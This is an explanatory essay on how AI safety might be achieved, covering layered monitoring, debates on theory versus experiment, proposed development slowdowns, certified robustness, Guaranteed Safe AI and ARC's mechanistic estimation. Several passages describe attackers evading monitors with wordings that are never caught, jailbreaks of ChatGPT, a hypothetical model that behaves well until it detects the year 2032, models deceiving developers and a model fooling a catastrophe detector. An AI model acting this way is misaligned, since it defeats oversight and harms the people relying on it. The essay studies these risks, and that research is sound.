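Readers of the essay objected that AI development is more continuous than the change from pump to vehicle, and asked why a new flaw should be considered likely rather than just possible. For an observer who starts from ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11/12 chance that the next upgrade will go well after ten without an irreparable failure, which leaves a risk of about 8 percent. The readers are right that this doesn't make disaster likely at any given step, but the risk is far too high for a failure that nobody can repair. More evidence about how the models work could raise or lower the estimate.

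Barak agrees that AI won't become safe without deliberate effort, but he doesn't expect theory or any "magic insight" to solve the problem. He thinks developers will need many layers of protection before and after release, as in computer security, and he considers detection more important than prevention. A model's refusals have failed once an attacker gets one useful answer, whereas a monitoring system can catch the attacker on any request. If a monitor has a 10 percent chance of catching each harmful request and an attacker needs to make 30, the attacker will go unnoticed only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). But if the attacker finds a wording that the monitor never catches, making 30 requests is no riskier for them than making one.

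Whether such methods will keep working depends on what future AI is like. Barak assumes it will largely be a scaled-up version of current models, so lessons learned now will still apply. He also doubts that a method that shows no sign of working today will work later. Byrnes expects a different kind of system, one that keeps learning as people do. He compares present safety work to making a car 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track, when the same car might fail almost every time at high speed in cold rain.

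Barak's own comparison with aviation also suggests that gradual improvement could be the right method and still be too slow. Modern airlines have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but the death rate per kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. At that pace, it falls by only about 17 percent in two years. Barak wrote in January 2025 that AI would reach roughly human-level technical ability within two to four years, and he concedes that "We don't have 50 years".

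### Kosoy and Shah on extrapolation

If lessons from experience don't automatically apply in new conditions, something else has to justify applying them there. The AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah argued online about whether that has to be mathematical theory. Kosoy maintained that trial and error is too expensive for a spaceship to Mars or a superintelligent AI. "Without theory you cannot extrapolate," Kosoy wrote, meaning that experiments help, but people need theory to know what they can safely infer from them.

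Shah replied that people constantly extrapolate without theorems, as when programmers solve new problems without proving their code correct. Kosoy mentioned making a sandwich that morning without a mathematical theory, and Shah pointed out that the ingredients had presumably been in a slightly new arrangement. Shah asked why people should trust that extrapolation but not a careful informal argument about AI.

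Kosoy answered that good informal reasoning about code could be turned into a proof with enough work, as could most published mathematics. Programmers also rely on methods for solving equations or steering machines because somebody has proved that those methods work. The assumptions behind such a proof are often only approximately true, but a mathematician can calculate how much an error in them would affect the result, and an engineer can check that the actual error is small enough.

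Shah also asked Kosoy to imagine an engineer who had never seen resonance destroy a bridge. Shah argued that this engineer would either fail to prove a bridge safe or prove it from unrealistic assumptions. Kosoy replied that a proof covering all outside forces up to a certain strength and within a certain range of frequencies would rule out resonance, even if the engineer had never heard of resonance.

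Kosoy is right that proofs have the advantage of covering every failure mode their assumptions allow, including ones nobody has named. But a proof that treated the wind as simply an outside force would have missed the twisting at Tacoma Narrows, where the force of the air depended on the bridge's own motion. Listing the assumptions helps only if somebody notices that one is false.

Much of the dispute depends on what "theory" means. Shah is right that people have extrapolated well without theorems, but Kosoy is mostly right if "theory" includes any sound account of how something works. Someone making a sandwich needs no theorems, for example, because they already know how bread and cheese behave, and a mistake would do little harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that societies tend to manage risks better where people have identified the causal mechanism, even when the technology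 is new. That finding does not require a mathematical account of the mechanism, so the argument for theory needs only the claim that reliable extrapolation depends on understanding the mechanism. Developers of large AI models have little of that understanding, mathematical or otherwise.

### An easy machine or a perfect one

Shah also argued that waiting for a perfect solution can be a mistake. Suppose somebody will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you must say whether there were more heads or tails. You can't see the flips, but you can build one of two machines. The easy machine reports each flip with a 1 percent chance of error. The perfect machine makes no errors, but you have only a 50 percent chance of finishing it in time.

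The easy machine gives the wrong answer only if its errors change the majority. The chance of exactly one error in 21 flips is about 17 percent. That error matters only if the flips split 11 to 10 (about 34 percent) and it falls on one of the 11 flips in the majority (about 52 percent). Multiplying these gives about 3 percent, and cases with several errors bring the total to about 3.4 percent. The plan to use the perfect machine fails 25 percent of the time, because half the time the machine isn't ready and you have to guess, and half of those guesses are wrong.

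If you must answer exactly once, the easy machine is clearly better, because its chance of error is 3.4 percent instead of 25 percent. That holds whether a mistake would lose a dollar or a life, but other changes to the problem can reverse the choice. In the table, g is the gain from a right answer and L is the loss from a wrong one.

| Situation | Easy machine | Perfect machine | Better choice |
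|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, which you must give | 3.4% chance of error | 25% chance of error | Easy |
| One answer, which you may decline to give | Worth 0.966g − 0.034L | Worth 0.5g | Perfect, if L is more than about 14g |
| 30 answers, and one error is fatal | 36% chance of survival | 50% chance of survival | Perfect |
| One answer, but the easy machine misreports about 15% of flips in use | About 25% chance of error | 25% chance of error | Neither |

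The second row applies to people who would rather do without advanced AI than risk an irreparable failure. They can wait for the perfect machine and give no answer if it isn't ready. Waiting is the better plan if a wrong answer is more than about 14 times as bad as a right one is good, and human extinction could easily be that bad. The third row resembles the situation of a company that releases one model after another. The easy machine's chance of surviving falls below 50 percent at the 21st answer.

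The last row shows how much distribution shift can matter. A machine that misreports 1 percent of flips in the laboratory but 15 percent in use has lost its whole advantage. Shah's example gives the error rate, but developers of advanced AI have to estimate their systems' error rates from tests. Shah offered the example to show that an easier, riskier option can be better, not as a model of AI safety.

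Kosoy preferred to work towards realistic mathematical models while preparing fallbacks. In the coin example, someone with enough resources for both machines can use the perfect one if it is ready and the easy one otherwise, which halves the chance of error from 3.4 percent to 1.7 percent. This is better than either plan alone, but it doesn't help if work on one machine takes people needed for the other.

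### Whether theory can arrive in time

The 50 percent chance that the perfect machine would be ready was made up for the example, and the chance for AI theory may be lower. Pragmatists point out that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, has advanced mainly through experiment. Mathematical proofs have done little to make the networks more capable, so it seems optimistic to expect proofs to make them safe.

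Defenders of theory reply that theorists have predicted some failures of machine-learning systems before anyone saw them in practice. They also think safety may require sacrificing some performance. A theory too weak to cover the most capable systems might still cover simpler ones, much as engineers who couldn't calculate flutter could still avoid it by building a heavy, deep bridge. This is a reasonable reply to the pragmatists, but companies would have a reason to ignore the theory, because the simpler systems would be less useful.

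Scientists can identify a danger in time to act on it even if their theory is incomplete. In 1974 two scientists reported that the fluorocarbon gases in aerosol sprays might destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The United States then banned most of these sprays before anyone had direct evidence of harm. The early calculations identified the right gases, although they were incomplete and didn't predict the seasonal hole in the ozone layer that researchers reported over Antarctica in 1985. However, AI researchers have no foundation comparable to the well-established physics and chemistry that atmospheric chemists could start from.

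Soares argues that people should understand a problem in principle before they try to solve it in practice. His favourite example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, and in 1950 Claude Shannon explained how to program a computer to play it perfectly, given unlimited computing power. But the example also suggests that practical results can be slow to follow theory. Soares notes that it took another 46 years to get from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the program that beat the human world champion.

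AI may shorten such delays. In October 2026, an AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which human experts had failed to do in 27 years, so the past pace of human theorists may be a poor guide to future progress. But the hypothesis was an exact statement that a computer could check. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for a general-purpose AI to be safe, and a proof of the wrong statement could do harm.

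Barak has another reason to doubt that an "AI scientist" will solve the problem. He expects no clear interval between AI becoming able to do expert research and companies using powerful agents everywhere, so the safety research would arrive after the danger had begun. The essay about steam engines adds that the more of this research people hand over to AI, the harder it becomes to tell whether it is any good. A reader of Barak's essay replied that AI could still produce many useful insights, even if none solved the problem alone. That is likely, and it is a reason to use AI for safety research, but not to count on the research finishing before the most dangerous systems are in use.

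### Slowing down so that feedback can arrive

Slowing AI development would give researchers more time to learn from experience and to develop theory. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now learn from them. He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

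Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and slower development overall. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has started with 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Amodei opposes a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible, might let authoritarian states build the technology first, and would delay great benefits.

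Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time this would gain. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a 60-to-90-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait delays it by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps applying the wait. Anthropic has also postponed one large training run by six weeks, which delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days in the model. These are median estimates and very uncertain. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Because the United States isn't that far ahead of China, this would probably require an international agreement.

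Olle Häggström, a harsher critic, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the new plan to slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. If models reach a dangerous level of ability after six more generations, 14 days for each adds up to only 84 days.

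Slowing down AI development makes it safer only if the extra time reveals where the dangers are. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests at once, each lasting an hour. In 14 days it completes 336,000 of them. If none fails, the 3/n bound puts the failure rate below about 1 in 110,000. Even a short delay therefore allows many trials, but it leaves little time to find out why a model misbehaved, change how it is trained and check whether the change worked. A longer delay wouldn't make a sandbox resemble the outside world, although it might let a developer release a model in smaller stages.

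Delay can also increase the chance that theory is ready. In the coin example, a delay would have to raise the perfect machine's chance from 50 percent to about 93 percent before that machine became the better choice when a single answer is required. If Lifland is right that years of work are still needed, a few months will not raise the chance nearly that much.

Amodei believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. This matters because a short delay is enough only if careful practice mostly works already. If learned rules fail when AI becomes much more capable, a company that waits 60 days will still be relying on those rules when the wait ends.

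The decision about pace also depends on who makes it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) proposes that government agencies impose a moratorium on a risky new technology while they organise experiments to find out how dangerous it is. Without a moratorium, the industry may be powerful enough to block a rule by the time an agency has enough evidence to justify it.

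Regulators of recombinant DNA did something similar, and they could relax their rules because most experts trusted the results of the worst-case experiments. An AI moratorium of this kind would need experiments that could show when it was safe to continue, and researchers have not yet agreed on what those experiments would be.

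## What a theory of AI safety can supply so far

Theorists can already prove a few things about AI systems. One of the best-known results concerns image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering a picture so slightly that people don't notice. Many proposed defences stopped the known attacks but failed against new ones, so some researchers looked for a guarantee that would cover every alteration up to a given size.

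### A guarantee about image labels

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives such a guarantee for any classifier that still works on noisy pictures. In *randomized smoothing*, a program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to the colour values in each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

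Suppose the classifier gives label A to a share pA of the noisy copies, and gives no other label to more than a share pB. An attacker then moves the picture a distance d, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, and this limits how much the shares can change. In the worst case, A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and the runner-up's share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. Label A still wins if d is less than

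R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64. No change smaller than this can alter the label, even if the attacker uses a method not yet invented.

The user still has to estimate the shares by testing. If all 3,000 noisy copies get label A, pA is above 0.999 by the 3/n bound, and R is about 1.5. With 300,000 copies, R rises only to about 2.1, so extra testing soon adds little to R.

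The certified property is also very narrow. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, which this method measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, moves the picture a distance of about 1.5. The change is invisible, but the distance is more than twice the radius of 0.64. The certificate doesn't show that the original label was right. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label against changes smaller than 0.5 for 49 percent of pictures.

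Researchers later certified regions of other shapes, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also mentions a series of negative results about smoothing. Even a much larger radius would not remove the main limitation. The guarantee is possible because "the label stays the same" is an exact statement, and most of what people want from an AI system is harder to state exactly.

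### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

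Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a 100-litre tank. Each minute it chooses how much water to let in, and people draw off an unpredictable amount.

- The world model is that the next level equals the present level plus the inflow minus the water used, and that people never put water back.
- The specification is that the level must never exceed 100 litres.
- The verifier checks each command before it reaches the pump, and blocks any inflow larger than 100 minus the present level.

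If the tank holds x litres now, it will hold at most x + (100 − x) = 100 litres a minute later. The same is true of every later minute, so a tank that starts below 100 litres never overflows. The proof depends only on the check, so the AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands. Supporters call such a check a *gatekeeper*.

The real tank may not match the model, because a sensor can stick or rain can get in. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the specification holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million per minute, the tank is safe for a day with probability at least 99.86 percent, but for a year with probability at least 59 percent. Justifying that value of ε by the 3/n bound would also take almost six years of observation without a single error in the model.

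The main argument for this approach is that tests can't rule out failures that testers didn't find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges, reporting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Theory surely helped, but steel also replaced iron and timber, and governments began to require inspections, so we can't tell from these two figures how much of the improvement came from theory.

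### Modelling the world and defining harm

A tank is easy to model, but critics doubt that the method can go much further. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. It adds that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world.

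One proposed application is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. According to the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a proof about what DNA does in the body would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters answer that the machine needs only a list of approved sequences and a proof that it makes nothing else. That is a good answer for the machine, because whether a sequence is on the list is an exact question. But biologists still have to decide which sequences to approve, and the proof doesn't cover their judgement.

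Dalrymple and colleagues make three more general replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee correspondingly weaker. Every other safety method also relies on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. An AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible.

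The first two replies are sound, although stating an assumption doesn't make it true. The third is weaker, because an AI could carry out one harmful plan with a model of a small part of the world, while a guarantee needs a model that covers every plan. The verifier also couldn't use an accurate model inside the AI unless people could extract and check it.

The specification may be even harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague, and that a formal rule against harmful advice would require a very detailed world model because the effect of advice depends on so many facts. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system may satisfy the substitute without preventing the harm. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

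One way around the problem is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can define exactly what a camera image of a pedestrian looks like, but engineers can require that a car never hit a pedestrian. Another way is to write a rule that forbids more than necessary, such as one denying an AI any internet connection. Such a rule is easy to state and may be enough for safety, but it also rules out most of what customers would pay for. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing and criticising specifications and by finding cases in which two versions conflict. People would still have to decide which version was right in each case.

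### What cheaper proofs change

Critics have also long complained that proofs take too much work. The proof for a single compiler, CompCert, took about three person-years. Dalrymple and colleagues agreed in 2024 that proving even fairly simple properties of software required highly specialised work, but they thought AI could learn to do much of it.

That forecast has held up fairly well. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote computer-checked proofs for three of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. By October 2026 AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also with a computer-checked version of the proof. Both results weaken the objection that only scarce human specialists can write formal proofs, though neither shows how much work it would take to verify a large AI system.

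In both cases, though, the AI started from an exact statement. For the olympiad, people translated the problems into formal language by hand before AlphaProof began, and faster proving doesn't speed up that step.

Suppose a team spends 10 weeks writing a specification and 90 weeks proving that a program meets it. If AI makes the proof a hundred times faster, the project takes about 11 weeks, with more than nine tenths of it spent on the specification. Faster proofs also make it easy to prove that a program meets a flawed specification. The tank's specification forbids overflow but not running dry, so a controller that never lets in any water meets it.

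The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small experiment with a neural network that had learned to add. An automated tool worked out the network's method and rewrote it as ordinary code. The researchers then proved, with little effort, that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. Because the code replaces the network, they didn't have to prove anything about the network itself. But this worked because addition has an exact definition, and nobody has one for good medical advice.

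The same talk proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and compares this ban to the rules for selling drugs. But drug regulators get their figures from trials on people, so the comparison supports asking developers for a number more than asking them for a proof.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is probably the largest publicly funded test of these ideas. David Dalrymple designed it, and it has run since mid-2024. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration might persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

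The programme has since changed course twice. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled a competition to choose a team to build specialised AI for the programme. Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. The programme moved £18 million from that work to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

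The second change came in 2026, when Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code running on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in 2027.

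The stated reasons for these changes are the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the changes aren't evidence that the original mathematics was impossible. However, the programme has moved towards problems with exact specifications. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems. Engineers can state which connections a firewall should allow. An earlier American programme had already produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board.

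A verified firewall would limit the damage that a misbehaving AI, or a criminal using one, could do, but it wouldn't show that the AI itself behaves safely. The revised plan also depends on AI to write most of the proofs. A proof checker can catch an invalid proof, but as Nora Ammann notes, trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People have to check those themselves, so part of the programme is research on making them easier to read.

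### Estimating behaviour without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, is working on a different kind of theory. ARC wants to calculate how often a neural network will do something, rather than strictly prove it, by analysing the network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The goal is for these calculations to be at least as accurate as running tests with the same computing power.

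Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. A tester could estimate the three separate chances with about three million inputs, but seeing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, which is too many to test. The same multiplication failed for Knight and Leveson's programs, so the estimate is reliable only if the structure does show independence.

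ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it follows from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC researchers admit that they have no exact definition, but a single unit of a network illustrates the idea. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by running random inputs through the unit would take about 3,400 inputs to get within about 0.01.

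A unit in the next layer adds up the outputs of many such units, so its own input also roughly follows a bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) carries the calculation through a whole network, one layer at a time. The method tracks quantities called *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones measure how the units vary together, and higher-order ones measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

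In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method beat random testing over a wide range of computing budgets, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the computation. Its advantage was greater for rare events. In one experiment, random testing with the same budget could run 5,695 inputs, too few to estimate the probability of events much rarer than 1 in 5,700. The method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that with an error below 30 percent.

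These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's method often takes longer to run than testing because its software isn't optimised. The larger limitation is that the networks were untrained, with random weights.

### A prediction and its test

The theory behind the method predicted that the squared error would shrink in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units in each layer of the network and K is the highest order of cumulant the method tracks. Doubling the width should therefore halve the error when K is 1 and divide it by 16 when K is 4.

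Wu and colleagues tested this on networks between 4 and 256 units wide, using about 17 billion random inputs per network to find the right answers. In the wider networks, the error followed the predicted curve closely. In the narrowest networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. Without two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width, as the theory predicted. The proof covers only units described by polynomials, but the experiments used ReLU units, so they also tested an extrapolation beyond the proof.

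This is a better record than most theories of neural networks have, but it is a long way from a safety claim, for four reasons:

- The prediction concerns networks before training, and the behaviour people worry about comes from training.
- It concerns the average error over many random networks, so a particular network can be an exception.
- The inputs are random numbers from a known bell curve, and nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot.
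- The quantity it estimates is an average output. Nobody has a formula for harm either.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with depth, scaling as (L/n)ᴷ for a network with L hidden layers of n units each. Tracking another order of cumulants would then reduce the error by a factor of about 64 in a network with four layers of 256 units, but only about 8 in one with 32 such layers.

ARC's public contest in 2026 is consistent with this. The first phase asked for estimates of random networks with 32 layers of 256 units, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of random testing. The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units, partly to make ARC's kind of method more competitive. This brought the ratio of depth to width, L/n, back to 1/64.

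### Networks that have learned something

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made much less progress with trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* describes a set of tiny trained networks, some of which learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

One of these has 10 weights and reads only two numbers, so it just has to find the smaller. ARC showed that near the line where the two numbers are equal, the network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ depend on the weights. If a₀ and a₁ were equal, it would never make a mistake there. They differ by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from the correct one. The network is wrong only for inputs between the two lines, and these fill two thin slivers with a combined angle of 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is about

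1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

The measured rate was very close to this. The calculation took a few operations, while random testing would have needed tens of thousands of inputs.

The table compares this with ARC's results for other networks.

| Network | Trained? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hidden layers, 256 units wide | No | Much better than random testing |
| 8 hidden layers, 256 units wide | No | Worse than random testing once K reaches 4 |
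| 10 weights | Yes | Much better than random testing |
| 32 weights | Yes | About as good as random testing |
| 432 weights | Yes | No estimate that can compete with random testing |

The researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 units do in the network with 432 weights. These units keep track of the largest number so far, sometimes leaving one number out. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. ARC would consider matching random testing on this network a major breakthrough, and commercial language models have billions of weights.

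### Rare failures

ARC studies failures that hardly ever happen in tests because they may become common later. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. The model would pass every test that contained no sign of that date.

Ordinary training has the same weakness. If a dangerous event happens on one input in ten million and training uses a million random inputs, there is about a 90 percent chance that the event never appears, in which case the model doesn't learn to avoid it. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how training could reduce the event's probability directly, without producing an example, if the developer could calculate that probability from the weights. In a first trial, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a very small network to imitate another.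 This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

To apply this to a real model, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would first need a way to recognise what the model has learned. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the plan, proposes watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it forms. Examining only the finished network may not work, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn how it works by reading it. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

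ARC would also need to describe the inputs that real users send, and it accepts that this requires ordinary sampling. It sensibly treats these inputs differently from the model itself. Training rewards a model for looking good to its developers, so the model may end up deceiving them, but no such reward shaped the mix of homework questions and requests for relationship advice that users send. However, an attacker can choose unusual inputs on purpose, so a description of ordinary users' inputs wouldn't cover attacks.

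The last missing piece of ARC's plan is a formula that scores how good or bad a model's output is. ARC once suggested building a "catastrophe detector" from existing AI models, but a more capable model might learn to fool it. The formula could be impractically slow to compute, as long as it was mathematically exact. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of the plan and doesn't expect to be able to test ideas about it for years.
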